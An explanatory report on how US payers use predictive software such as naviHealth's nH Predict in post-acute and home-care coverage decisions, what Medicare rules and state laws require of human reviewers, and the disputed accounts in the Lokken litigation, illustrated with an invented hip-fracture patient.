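# Human review of algorithm-assisted coverage decisions in home-based and post-acute care

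## Care after hospital and at home, and how payers review it

Health insurers and public programs in the United States review much of the care that people receive after a hospital stay or because they cannot manage alone at home. They decide whether to cover the care and for how many days, visits or hours. Many payers now use software to help. Some of this software estimates how long a patient will need a nursing facility, and some turns an assessment of a disabled person into a weekly allotment of help. The law still requires an individual decision for each person. Payers usually cite human review as the safeguard, but whether it works as they claim is disputed.

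Medicare and Medicaid are the two public programs that matter most here. Medicare is federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Medicaid, which the states run with federal money, covers people with low incomes. In traditional Medicare, also called fee-for-service, the government pays hospitals and other providers directly for care. In Medicare Advantage, private plans deliver Medicare benefits for a fixed monthly payment per member. According to KFF, a health policy research organization, 55 percent of eligible beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage in 2026.

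### The places and services

Post-acute care is care after a hospital stay, in a facility or at home. About 41 percent of hospital discharges in traditional Medicare led to it in 2023, according to *Post-acute care* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

A skilled nursing facility (SNF) provides daily nursing or therapy that requires professional skill. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days in one spell of illness, normally only if the patient first spent three days in a hospital. Most SNFs also house long-term residents, whose care Medicare does not cover (MedPAC, *Skilled nursing facility services*, 2026), so a patient can lose Medicare coverage while staying in the same building.

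An inpatient rehabilitation facility (IRF) holds a hospital license and offers the most intensive therapy, often to people recovering from strokes or brain injuries. Patients must be likely to benefit from the program and able to take part in it, which typically involves at least two kinds of therapy for a total of three hours a day, five days a week, supervised by a rehabilitation physician.

Despite their name, long-term care hospitals (LTCHs) treat critically ill people who remain sick for weeks, many of them with respiratory failure. A hospital qualifies as an LTCH only if its average stay exceeds 25 days. MedPAC's *Long-Term Care Hospitals Payment System* (2024) reports only 330 LTCHs, with 59,000 stays in fiscal year 2023.

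A home health agency (HHA) sends nurses and therapists to the patient's home for part-time or intermittent skilled care. To qualify, the patient must be homebound, meaning leaving home takes considerable effort. Traditional Medicare does not limit the number of visits while the patient still qualifies.

The table gives traditional Medicare's terms for these four settings. The lengths of stay and the home health payment are MedPAC's figures for 2023 or 2024. The payments per stay are for 2023, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The patient's charges are for 2026.

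| Setting | Average length | Medicare pays by the | Average Medicare payment | Patient pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNF | 30.7 days | day | $16,000 per stay | Nothing for 20 days, then $217 a day |
| IRF | 12.4 days | stay | $24,000 per stay | Hospital deductible of $1,736 unless already met; daily charges after day 60 |
| LTCH | Over 25 days | stay | $43,000 per stay | Same as IRF |
| HHA | 49.3 days | 30-day period | $1,937 per period | Nothing |

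Long-term services and supports (LTSS) are continuing help with daily activities such as bathing and eating, provided in a nursing home or by an aide at home. A person may need them for life. Medicaid pays for most of this help. MedPAC (2025) reported that about 1.2 million Medicare beneficiaries live in nursing homes, where Medicaid pays for most care and Medicare covers only limited skilled care after a hospital stay. For someone who stays at home, the state program often decides how many hours of an aide's time to cover each week.

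The post-acute settings overlap in the patients they treat. A patient with a capable spouse may go home with visiting nurses, while a similar patient who lives alone may go to an SNF. When MedPAC interviewed the directors of hospital stroke centers, each had clear rules for using IRFs, but the rules differed widely between centers. The evidence is best for stroke, where studies have found better results in IRFs than in SNFs. For hip fracture and joint replacement, the studies conflict. The commission wrote, "No easy algorithm can predict whether a beneficiary requires intensive therapy." When a payer questions a placement, both the payer and the doctor who ordered it may therefore have a reasonable case.

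### Two points of decision

Utilization management is a payer's review of whether care is needed and covered, before or while the patient receives it. Prior authorization is approval that a payer requires before care starts. In continued-stay review, the payer considers during a stay or course of care whether coverage should continue. In both, the reviewer judges medical necessity, meaning whether the service is reasonable and needed for this patient under the payer's coverage rules.

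When a payer refuses prior authorization, the patient is usually still in a hospital bed, with staff around her. A refusal at continued-stay review comes partway through recovery and sets a last covered day. Neither refusal forbids the care, but someone other than the payer has to pay for it.

Medicare Advantage plans routinely require prior authorization. According to KFF, 95 percent of enrollees in 2026 are in plans that require it for SNF stays, and insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions of all kinds in 2024. Traditional Medicare rarely uses prior authorization, apart from a few trials, and relies more on checking claims. From such checks, the government estimated 2024 improper payment rates of 29 percent for IRFs, mostly because of lack of medical necessity, and 17 percent for SNFs, mostly because of insufficient paperwork, according to MedPAC.

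Plans vary widely in how closely they review requests for care. Thomas, Daus and colleagues (2025), in *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*, interviewed 44 leaders of plans, home health agencies and the management companies that plans hire to run reviews. Some plans approved home health automatically, some quickly checked eligibility, and others required complete records before authorizing anything. The hired companies can also deny requests on plans' behalf, as the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

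### One broken hip, six chances to refuse

Joan Pruitt, an invented patient, is 81, lives alone in a house with stairs, and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan that requires approval for all post-acute care. She falls and breaks a hip, and a surgeon repairs it. Four days later she can walk ten steps with a walker and a therapist's hand on her back. A payer can deny coverage at six points in the care that follows.

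1. Her hospital doctor believes that she could manage three hours of therapy a day and requests an IRF. The plan refuses, on the ground that an SNF would be enough.
2. The doctor requests an SNF. The plan could refuse this too and offer home health instead. Joan waits in the hospital for the answer, and waiting has a cost: discharge planners told interviewers working for MedPAC that some patients weakened so much during such delays that they no longer qualified for an IRF.
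3. The plan approves a first week in the SNF. As the week ends, the facility sends its therapy notes, and a reviewer either extends coverage or sets a last covered day. This step can recur several times in one stay. By now the staff have watched Joan in therapy for a week, which nobody had done when the plan approved her admission. If coverage stops before she can climb her stairs, she can go home anyway, appeal, or pay for further days herself.
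4. Joan goes home, and an agency asks to start nursing and therapy. The plan can refuse or simply take its time. Federal rules call for a first assessment within 48 hours of the referral or the return home, so the agency must choose between breaching the rule and working without a promise of payment. Thomas and colleagues heard from agencies that did each.
5. The agency's care plan has 15 visits over 60 days. The insurer authorizes six, and the agency has to apply again for more. The numbers are real, from one agency leader's account to the same researchers.
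6. Therapy ends, and Joan still cannot bathe safely by herself. Medicare does not cover long-term care. If her income and savings are low enough, she can apply to her state's Medicaid program, which may find her ineligible or grant fewer hours than she asked for.

Traditional Medicare would not normally have required advance approval for the care requested in the first five steps. Any later dispute over whether she needed that care would mostly have been between the government and the provider.

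### Who gains from a shorter or longer stay

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set monthly amount per enrollee. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medicare Advantage in 2026* that the amount depends on the county, the health of the plan's enrollees, the plan's quality rating and its estimated costs. The payment does not rise if Joan stays an extra week in an SNF, so the plan bears the cost of that week, or keeps the money if she leaves. According to MedPAC, a plan can save money by choosing a cheaper setting, shortening the SNF stay, or leaving the patient in the hospital long enough to avoid post-acute care.

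CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, calculated in 2019 that refusing prior authorization requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the previous year. That figure comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report based on documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

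Providers have the opposite incentive. Traditional Medicare pays an SNF by the day, so a longer stay brings in more money. SNFs, IRFs and home health agencies have earned margins above 10 percent on traditional Medicare patients for most of the past two decades. An SNF patient pays nothing until day 21, so she also has little financial reason to leave sooner. Medicare Advantage plans negotiate their own rates, but where a contract pays by the day, the provider has the same incentive.

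Payment incentives can also bias the patient records that reviewers rely on. MedPAC compared assessments of patients who moved from one post-acute setting to another and found that the two facilities often recorded different levels of function for the same person, with the differences favoring higher payment.

MedPAC considers it an open question whether review removes waste or care that people need. Insurers defend review by pointing to uneven facilities. AHIP, their trade association, told MedCity News (2026) that the cost and quality of post-acute care vary widely. Better support comes from Medicare's experiments with paying hospitals and groups of doctors to hold down total spending. Participants used less post-acute care, often through shorter SNF stays, and measured quality generally held up, which suggests that some of the days were surplus. However, two-thirds of nursing homes in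 an industry survey reported denials or delays of medically necessary care at least weekly, though nursing homes have an interest in that answer. Even if a program cuts surplus days overall, it can still send Joan home too early.

### What the software does, and what the person does

Software can sort requests, predict what a patient will need, or decide.

In sorting, a program approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a nurse or doctor. Insurers stress that this is not denial. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that artificial intelligence does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter, who is not neutral because she is an executive at a firm that handles billing for providers, accepts that this is technically true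 but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway." If she is right, the software affects a patient's chances of approval before any clinician opens the file, even if clinicians make every denial.

A predictive program uses data on earlier patients to estimate something about a current patient, such as how many days she will need in an SNF. The best-known example is nH Predict, a tool from the contractor naviHealth. The estimate doesn't itself decide coverage, but it comes close to doing so if coverage ends on the predicted discharge date unless somebody objects. Insurers have also considered predicting things other than a patient's need for care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored how to forecast which post-acute care denials patients would appeal.

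Software makes a coverage decision when its output takes effect without a person's judgment. Plans and management companies told Thomas and colleagues that some online portals through which agencies request home health use an algorithm or fixed criteria, instead of human review, to determine whether care and further visits are appropriate. Other portals only send the request to a clinical team. Automatic approval can still leave a patient without some of the care requested. If a program automatically approved six of the 15 visits that Joan's agency wanted, it also refused the other nine.

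Human-in-the-loop means that a person must act before an algorithm's output takes effect. The definition doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so it covers both a doctor who reads the whole chart and calls the surgeon and one who only clicks "confirm."

In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a system called Machine Assisted Prior Authorization, according to internal company records described by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The committee was told that a doctor or nurse would still have to verify the main evidence, and that in testing the system had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Reviewers may have previously spent those minutes searching through faxed pages, in which case the patient lost nothing, or they may have spent them thinking about the patient. Tests of another model earlier that year produced faster reviews and more refusals.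 According to the committee's minutes, refusals rose because the original reviewers had missed contrary evidence. That may be true, but refusals could also have risen because reviewers had begun to defer to the model.

The subcommittee's staff warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even where a company uses the software only to approve care. Insurers and their critics can agree that a licensed clinician signed a denial, but they dispute whether she read the therapy notes, how long she had to review the case, and whether she was free to reject the software's recommendation.

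## What the law requires of a medical necessity decision

Federal rules require a Medicare Advantage plan to consider a patient's own records before it denies coverage as medically unnecessary. A plan breaks these rules if nobody there looks at the therapy notes. The rules set no minimum time for the review, and they do not address how freely a reviewer may reject a software recommendation.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, wrote most of these rules. They appear in title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR) and bind every Medicare Advantage plan. CMS also issues manuals and memos explaining how it interprets the rules. A memo cannot change a regulation, but plans have good reason to follow one because CMS audits them.

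### What a plan must weigh

Under section 422.101(c)(1), in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, a plan must base every medical necessity decision on all of the following:

- Medicare's coverage criteria, together with any criteria of the plan's own that the rules permit
- whether the service is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute
- the patient's medical history (for example diagnoses and functional status), physician recommendations and clinical notes
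- the involvement of the plan's medical director, where appropriate

A plan that applies the correct criteria to a patient it knows only by age and diagnosis has skipped the third item.

CMS put this list into the regulations in April 2023 through a final rule, CMS-4201-F, that governs coverage from January 2024. CMS explained in the Federal Register (2023) that the list came from longstanding guidance in its manual for managed care plans. Some commenters asked CMS to make the treating clinician's judgment the primary factor in certain decisions about admission or transfer to another level of care. CMS answered that plans must consider physician recommendations, but it did not rank them above the other items on the list.

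The coverage criteria are mostly those of traditional Medicare, including the payment requirements for SNFs, home health and IRFs (section 422.101(b)(2)). CMS explained one consequence in a February 6, 2024 memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. If a hospital doctor orders care in a particular type of facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the plan cannot deny the admission or redirect her elsewhere. Joan Pruitt's plan refused an IRF because it said an SNF would be enough. That is not a valid reason if she meets the IRF criteria. To deny the admission, the plan would have to find that she did not meet them, perhaps because she could not take part in intensive therapy. It may still offer her the SNF as an alternative, and she may accept.

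Some commenters had objected that such strict adherence would raise costs and stop plans from steering patients to equivalent, cheaper care. One pointed out that traditional Medicare's payment rules encourage SNFs to prolong stays. That incentive is real, but the skilled-care tests already exclude days a patient does not need, so the incentive is a reason to apply those tests carefully.

A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established." Section 422.101(b)(6) recognizes three such situations:

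1. A general Medicare provision needs additional criteria before anyone can apply it consistently. The plan must then demonstrate that the clinical benefits of its criteria are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.
2. A national or local coverage determination, which is a written Medicare policy on a particular service, explicitly leaves room for coverage beyond the cases it lists.
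3. Medicare has no criteria for the service at all.

In each situation, the plan must publish the criteria, the evidence and its reasoning. The evidence must come from widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical literature, such as large controlled trials and systematic reviews. CMS ruled out unpublished evidence and evidence derived solely from a plan's internal analyses.

This restricts what a plan can do with a predictive tool. Suppose a company uses its data on earlier hip fracture patients to estimate 17 SNF days for Joan, and her plan treats day 17 as the limit. The plan has then turned the estimate into a coverage criterion, which the company's private data could not justify. The estimate would be only a forecast if the plan applied the same test to Joan's eighteenth day as to her sixteenth.

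A plan must meet these requirements even when another company owns the software. In the 2023 rule, CMS told plans to understand the clinical evidence behind any criteria in a proprietary tool and to make it public. The agency added in the memo that published criteria are static, so a plan cannot use artificial intelligence to change them over time.

### The skilled-care tests for a nursing facility

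Medicare covers a beneficiary's care in a skilled nursing facility "only for days when he or she needs and receives care" at the required level, according to eCFR's *Hospital Insurance Benefits*. The test therefore applies to each day of a stay. Sections 409.31 to 409.35 set out its three parts.

1. The patient needs skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation daily. That normally means seven days a week, or at least five for rehabilitation where the service is not available every day. A break of a day or two, for instance because the patient is exhausted, does not end coverage.
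2. The care is for a condition that the hospital treated, or for one that arose while she was in the SNF for such a condition. A Medicare Advantage plan can also cover a direct admission without a hospital stay if a physician finds it medically appropriate.
3. As a practical matter, she can get those daily services only as an inpatient in an SNF. The reviewer considers her condition and whether cheaper alternatives are available and feasible. She passes if, say, daily travel to the nearest suitable clinic would be an excessive physical hardship.

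A service is skilled if it is so complex that only professional or technical personnel, or people they supervise, can perform it safely and effectively. Help with dressing, eating and using the toilet usually does not qualify, nor does supervision of exercises that the patient has already learned. An ordinarily simple task may qualify if the patient's complications make it risky.

One of the regulation's examples is close to Joan's case. An elderly patient with diabetes and angina (chest pain from heart disease) is recovering from surgery on a broken hip. A properly instructed layperson could handle her skin care, medicines, diet and exercise individually, but could not judge how they affect one another. Because of these interactions and her high risk of serious complications, managing the whole plan takes a nurse's skill. Another patient with the same fracture and a healthy heart might not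 need that skill. A model may well include diabetes and angina among its inputs, but the information about how stable the patient has been this week is in her nursing notes.

The regulations let a classification replace individual review in one situation. Under section 409.30, a patient whom the facility has correctly placed in certain payment categories counts as meeting the level-of-care requirement until the reference date of her first Medicare assessment, which can be no later than the eighth day. This rule can be used to grant coverage but not to deny it.

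### The tests for home health

Section 409.42 sets different conditions for care at home. The patient must be confined to the home and under the care of a physician or another permitted practitioner, who establishes a plan of care. She must also need at least one qualifying skilled service: intermittent nursing, physical therapy or speech-language pathology. Occupational therapy can keep her eligible after one of these services has qualified her. A Medicare-participating agency must provide the services.

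The regulations require individual assessment throughout care. The plan of care must specify the frequency and duration of visits that meet the patient's individual needs, and the practitioner must review it at least every 60 days. A therapist must reassess the patient's function at least every 30 days. A patient can receive more therapy than is typical for her condition if she needs it, but the agency must document why in her plan of care or functional assessment, and she can lose visits she needs if the record is inadequate.

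A task that an average person without medical training could perform is not skilled nursing, even if the patient lives alone and has no one to do it. That is why Joan can lose home health coverage while she still cannot bathe safely.

Section 409.44(a) comes closest to expressly barring decisions based on statistics. A reviewer may not deny home health coverage "solely" on the basis of what is generally true of people with similar diagnoses or general utilization data. The decision must rest on objective clinical evidence of the person's own need. The rule predates the current debate about artificial intelligence and applies equally to a nurse's rule of thumb and the output of a model trained on millions of records.

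The provision does not cover nursing facilities, and it refers only to decisions by Medicare Administrative Contractors, the private companies that process traditional Medicare claims. There is a good argument that it also binds Medicare Advantage plans, because section 422.101(b)(2) requires them to follow the home health coverage conditions in part 409. A plan could answer that the provision is an instruction to contractors about how to decide, not a coverage condition. Both limits have mattered less since 2024, because section 422.101(c) now imposes a similar duty directly on plans and applies it to nursing facilities as well.

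The other limit is the word "solely," which leaves room for general data alongside individual evidence. A neighboring provision on skilled nursing uses the same word with the opposite effect, requiring the reviewer to decide "solely upon the beneficiary's unique condition and individual needs." A literal reading would exclude statistical estimates, but CMS has not taken so strict a view, since it permits plans to use predictions as an aid.

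### *Jimmo*: the need for skill, not the hope of recovery

For years, patients' advocates complained that Medicare contractors cut off skilled care once a patient stopped improving. In 2011 Glenda Jimmo, a Vermont woman with complications of diabetes, and other plaintiffs brought a class action over this supposed "improvement standard." The government denied having such a standard but agreed to a settlement, which a federal court approved in *Jimmo v. Sebelius* in January 2013.

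CMS revised the home health and skilled nursing facility chapters of its benefit manual and added a section on how to document skilled care. Under the home health chapter, as excerpted in Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Medicare Benefit Policy Manual, Chapter 7*, coverage of a maintenance program now depends on the patient's need for skilled care, regardless of her potential for improvement. The purpose of skilled care may be to improve her condition, maintain it, or prevent or slow its decline.

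The settlement did not formally widen coverage. Section 409.32(c) already provided that a patient's restoration potential is not the deciding factor, with the example of a terminal cancer patient who needs skilled services. Section 409.44(c) allows coverage of therapy at home if the patient is expected to improve materially within a reasonable time, if a therapist's skill is needed to design a maintenance program, or if that skill is needed to carry out the program safely. Many patients who have stopped improving still meet none of these conditions, because an aide or a relative can help them repeat their exercises.

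*Jimmo* is directly relevant to prediction because nH Predict estimates functional gain as well as length of stay. A forecast that Joan will stop improving on day 17 is relevant to coverage based on improvement, but it doesn't show whether she will need a therapist to keep the ability she has regained. A reviewer who ends coverage because a patient has stopped improving, without considering maintenance, has applied only part of the test.

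### A prediction may assist but cannot decide

In the 2023 rule, CMS contrasted a decision based on the specific individual's circumstances with the use of software that "doesn't account for an individual's circumstances." Nearly every predictive tool uses some information about the individual, such as age, diagnosis and ability to walk, so a vendor could claim that its product accounts for those circumstances.

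The 2024 memo closed much of that gap. CMS noted that "algorithm" can mean anything from an if-then flow chart to a model that predicts future admissions. Plans may use such tools to assist with coverage decisions but remain responsible for compliance. A plan violates section 422.101(c) if its algorithm determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. Under that reading, a plan does not comply merely because its tool takes in a few facts about the patient.

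CMS then gave an example from post-acute care. A plan may use a tool to predict a patient's length of stay, but it may not end services based on that prediction alone. The patient must no longer meet the level-of-care requirements when services end, and CMS says the plan can determine this only by reassessing the patient before it issues the termination notice.

In a hypothetical case, Joan's predicted stay is 17 days and her plan wants to send a notice on day 14. If the plan schedules the notice at admission and nobody looks at her again, it has clearly broken the rule. If a clinician reviews her current condition and finds that she no longer needs daily skilled care, the plan has followed the rule, even if the date matches the forecast. The case is harder if a reviewer sees the 17-day forecast first, finds in the chart that Joan walked 50 feet yesterday, and signs. The plan can then cite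 a fact about Joan, but it may be impossible to tell from the file whether the reviewer based the decision on that fact or on the forecast.

The word "alone" therefore rules out only decisions based entirely on a prediction. The reassessment requirement protects patients more, because it requires a specific finding about the patient at a specific time. The reviewer still has to do some forecasting, because Medicare requires the facility to deliver the termination notice at least two days before covered services end. In Joan's case, the reviewer has to judge on day 14 or 15 what she will need after day 17. By then, a clinician has far more evidence than anyone had on the day she was admitted.

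If Joan uses Medicare's fast-track appeal for these terminations, the plan bears the burden of proof. It must give a specific and detailed explanation of why services are no longer necessary or covered, including the criteria it applied. An explanation that gave only an expected number of days would not meet that standard.

Some commenters asked CMS to require a minimum number of initial days in an SNF or IRF, but the agency treated the request as outside the scope of the rule. CMS did require that an approval for a course of treatment last as long as medically necessary to avoid disrupting care. However, a plan that approves a stay one week at a time can argue that it has approved nothing beyond the current week.

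### Who must review a denial

Section 422.566(d) requires a physician or other appropriate health care professional to review a medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. The reviewer must hold a current, unrestricted license. Many plans use physicians for these reviews, although federal law does not require it.

The 2023 rule tightened the qualifications for reviewers. The earlier text, which FindLaw reproduces, called for "sufficient medical and other expertise." The reviewer now needs expertise in the field of medicine or health care appropriate for the service, but not necessarily a matching specialty. A parallel rule for certain plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid benefits, in the version on CustomsMobile, does not always require the reviewer to share the treating physician's specialty.

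The duty also covers partial denials. If software automatically approved six of the 15 visits that Joan's agency requested and nobody with a license considered the other nine, the plan appears to have issued a partly adverse decision without the required review. Section 422.566(b)(3) treats a refusal to provide services "in whole or in part" as a formal coverage decision, so if the agency requested all 15 visits at once, the plan would have a weak argument that it had only postponed the other nine until the agency applied again. The same section also covers the premature end of a course of treatment that the plan had already authorized.

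A clinician must review a case only when the plan "expects to issue" an adverse decision, so a plan may automate approvals completely. By the time the reviewer opens a case, a person or an automated system has usually marked it for denial.

CMS also declined to require the person who signs a decision to read everything. Commenters reported that medical directors often decided cases without up-to-date patient data. They asked that a medical director have direct access to all the relevant information the plan holds and a responsibility to review it. CMS considered the existing duty sufficient because the plan and the staff who review requests must already examine the patient's own materials. The duty therefore belongs to the organization, which can divide the work. For example, a nurse might read 40 pages of notes and write a one-paragraph summary that a doctor uses to decide. If the summary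 leaves out a recent fall, the doctor can deny coverage in good faith without learning of it.

### Rules for later plan years

For the 2026 plan year, CMS proposed an explicit provision on artificial intelligence that would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The agency left that provision out of the final rule in April 2025. In the same rule, it clarified that a coverage decision made while a patient is receiving care counts as a formal decision with appeal rights, which helps patients facing continued-stay review.

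CMS amended section 422.101 again in April 2026, ahead of the 2027 plan year. According to the eCFR, the text in force that July contains no provision on artificial intelligence and still includes the four-item list that the 2024 memo interprets.

The loss of the 2026 proposal has a limited effect. The proposal was mainly about discrimination, and the memo already reminds plans of their duties under civil rights law and advises them to check a tool for bias before using it. The proposal would not have settled what a reviewer must read or how independent she must be.

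### State laws that put a clinician in charge

Several states have gone further than CMS. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity. Any tool a plan uses in its reviews must draw on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on a group data set. That last condition resembles the federal home health rule, but California applies it to the software itself.

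Other legislatures followed in 2025, and two of their laws took effect in 2026.

| State law | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care for medical necessity; a licensed clinician decides |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, or rely solely on group data |
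| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a medical necessity denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Mid-2026 | A medical director must personally review a denial and use independent medical judgment |

In Nebraska, as under the CMS memo, a denial can rest partly on an algorithm. The Texas law bars an algorithm from even partly making the denial, though a court might have to decide whether a system has "partly" made a denial when the doctor has seen its prediction. Arizona instead restricts the medical director, who may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That would cover a nurse's summary as well as a computer's output.

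These laws apply mainly to health insurance that states regulate, such as policies that people buy for themselves and coverage that an employer buys from an insurer. Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves are largely exempt from state insurance law under a federal statute, ERISA. Medicaid programs have separate federal duties to the people they assess.

States mostly cannot regulate Medicare Advantage plans. Under section 1856(b)(3) of the Social Security Act, federal standards for these plans preempt, or displace, state law, except for state laws on insurer licensing and plan solvency. A rule about who may deny a nursing facility stay fits neither exception. If Joan lived in California, SB 1120 would probably not protect her, though it would apply in full to a 60-year-old neighbor with an individual policy.

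Some claims that patients bring under state law survive preemption. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit over nH Predict, a federal judge dismissed several state-law claims in 2025 but allowed claims for breach of the insurance contract to continue. There is a reasonable case for uniform federal standards, since a national insurer would otherwise have to run the same Medicare benefit under dozens of different rules. But the patients most likely to need post-acute care then depend almost entirely on how precise CMS chooses to make those standards.

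### What the rules leave undefined

CMS has not said what counts as reassessing a patient. Under the strictest reading of the memo, a clinician would have to examine the patient in the facility. Under a looser reading, a reviewer in another state could read the latest therapy notes, and under the loosest, a form that the facility filled in several days earlier would be enough. The regulation requires the plan to use clinical notes, which suggests a review of records, but it does not specify how recent the notes must be.

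The law also sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A plan can therefore meet section 422.566(d) with a licensed reviewer whose workload makes careful reading impossible. A fixed number of minutes would be a crude rule, because some cases are simple and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The rules on independence are stricter on appeal than at the first decision. For the combined Medicare and Medicaid plans, the person who reconsiders a denial must not have taken part in the earlier decision or be a subordinate of anyone who did. Section 422.566(d) has no such condition for the original reviewer. She may work for the plan or its contractor, and the section does not bar her employer from comparing her decisions with the software's output. Such a comparison may give her a reason to agree with a forecast she would otherwise reject.

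The regulations also do not specify whether the reviewer should see the prediction. A plan could hide it until she has recorded her own judgment, so that the prediction does not influence her. Or it could show her the prediction and the facts behind it, so that she can catch an error such as a missing diagnosis. Both arrangements are lawful, as is showing her only the predicted date. CMS has authority to inspect a plan's decision tools and the evidence within them, as it explained in the Federal Register. The coverage rules do not expressly give Joan or her doctor a right to know the predicted date.

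## How a prediction tool and its human reviewers handle a nursing facility stay

Federal rules let a plan decide which of its reviewers see a prediction, and when. The fullest public record of how a company has handled this is about naviHealth, the contractor behind nH Predict. Most of that record comes from people with a stake in a lawsuit. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, described the process in its defense, and the patients who are suing describe a very different one. STAT, a health news outlet, obtained company documents and patient records that support parts of the patients' account. No court has yet decided which account is right.

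naviHealth began as SeniorMetrix, a small analytics firm. Tom Scully, who had run CMS under George W. Bush, bought it for $6 million and renamed it, as Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *Denied by AI*. Scully believed that many Medicare Advantage patients were spending 20 days in a nursing facility only because Medicare's rules allowed it. His company offered to manage a plan's members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and to share in any savings, so it gained when stays were shorter. It started reviewing care for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following May. The business took the name Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but both sides in the lawsuit still call it naviHealth.

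### From a patient's details to a predicted date

nH Predict compares a new patient with people who have already been through a nursing facility. Suppose that Joan Pruitt has just arrived at an SNF with her repaired hip. As journalists have described it, the tool works roughly like this:

1. It takes in facts about her. Ross and Herman listed diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* adds preexisting health conditions.
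2. It searches a database of past patients for people who resemble her. STAT put the size of the database at six million.
3. It uses what happened to those people to estimate what will happen to Joan. Staff receive the results in a report, which in STAT's description runs to six pages of numbers and graphs.

UnitedHealth Group confirmed in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed on February 4, that the tool estimates how much function a patient will gain in the SNF, how intensive her therapy will be and how long she will stay. It also estimates how much help she will need from caregivers afterward and how likely she is to return to the hospital, and it shows where similar members went when they left. The company added that the underlying data come only from SNF stays and that naviHealth does not use the tool for IRFs or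 LTCHs. If so, nH Predict played no part in the refusal to send Joan to an IRF, even if naviHealth made that decision.

The evidence about the inputs and the database is weaker. The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats STAT's description and cites the article as its source, so it does not independently confirm the description. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing that description. Because the paragraph also accuses the company of using the tool to pinpoint when to stop paying and to recommend refusing admission, it is unclear whether UnitedHealth disputes the six million patients, the list of inputs, or only the accusations.

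None of these accounts explains how the tool decides that two patients are similar, or how it turns many past stays into one figure. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, the tool's figure was 16.6 days. Medicare covers whole days, so the fraction suggests some kind of averaging. As of March 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performs in practice and had not released the results of any internal tests.

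An estimate based on past stays reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed skilled care. Paying facilities by the day encourages long stays, while a plan's refusal to pay can end a stay early, and the data would include both effects. If naviHealth keeps adding its own recent patients to the database, shorter covered stays could lower later estimates, but the company has not disclosed how it updates the data.

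### The reviewers and their work

naviHealth had about 2,300 clinicians in early 2026, according to the February filing. About 2,000 were care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. Some 460 of them worked on prior authorization and 1,500 on continued-stay review. Only about 122 of the clinicians were medical directors, the physicians who decide possible denials. A new medical director trains for eight to twelve weeks, partly under physicians who specialize in reviews for one type of facility.

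For Joan, the continued-stay process that UnitedHealth described would go as follows.

1. A coordinator keeps in touch with Joan, her family and the SNF, and helps to plan her discharge. The nH Predict report gives advance notice of what she may need at home, such as safety devices or a visiting nurse.
2. The coordinator sets dates for reviewing medical necessity. nH Predict helps with the dates, but the coordinator is responsible for the schedule and uses her own clinical judgment.
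3. On each date, she collects records from the SNF and reviews them. She may authorize more days, but she may not deny them.
4. If she cannot determine that more care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director.
5. The medical director reviews Joan's clinical information, applies Medicare's criteria to it, and approves or denies coverage. UnitedHealth says that he does this without relying on nH Predict.
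6. After a denial, the SNF gives Joan a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

If the staff follow this process, a physician considers every denial, as the federal rules permit, and the tool serves a useful purpose. Joan could be in danger if she went home before anyone had prepared for it. UnitedHealth also argued that the periodic reviews are consistent with assessments that Medicare requires. That comparison is weak because the regulation it cited requires the SNF to assess its patients for payment, whereas a coordinator's review can lead to the end of coverage.

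Whether 122 physicians are enough depends on how many cases reach them. naviHealth has about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator referred one case per working day, a medical director would have about half an hour for each case, and three referrals a day would reduce that to about ten minutes.

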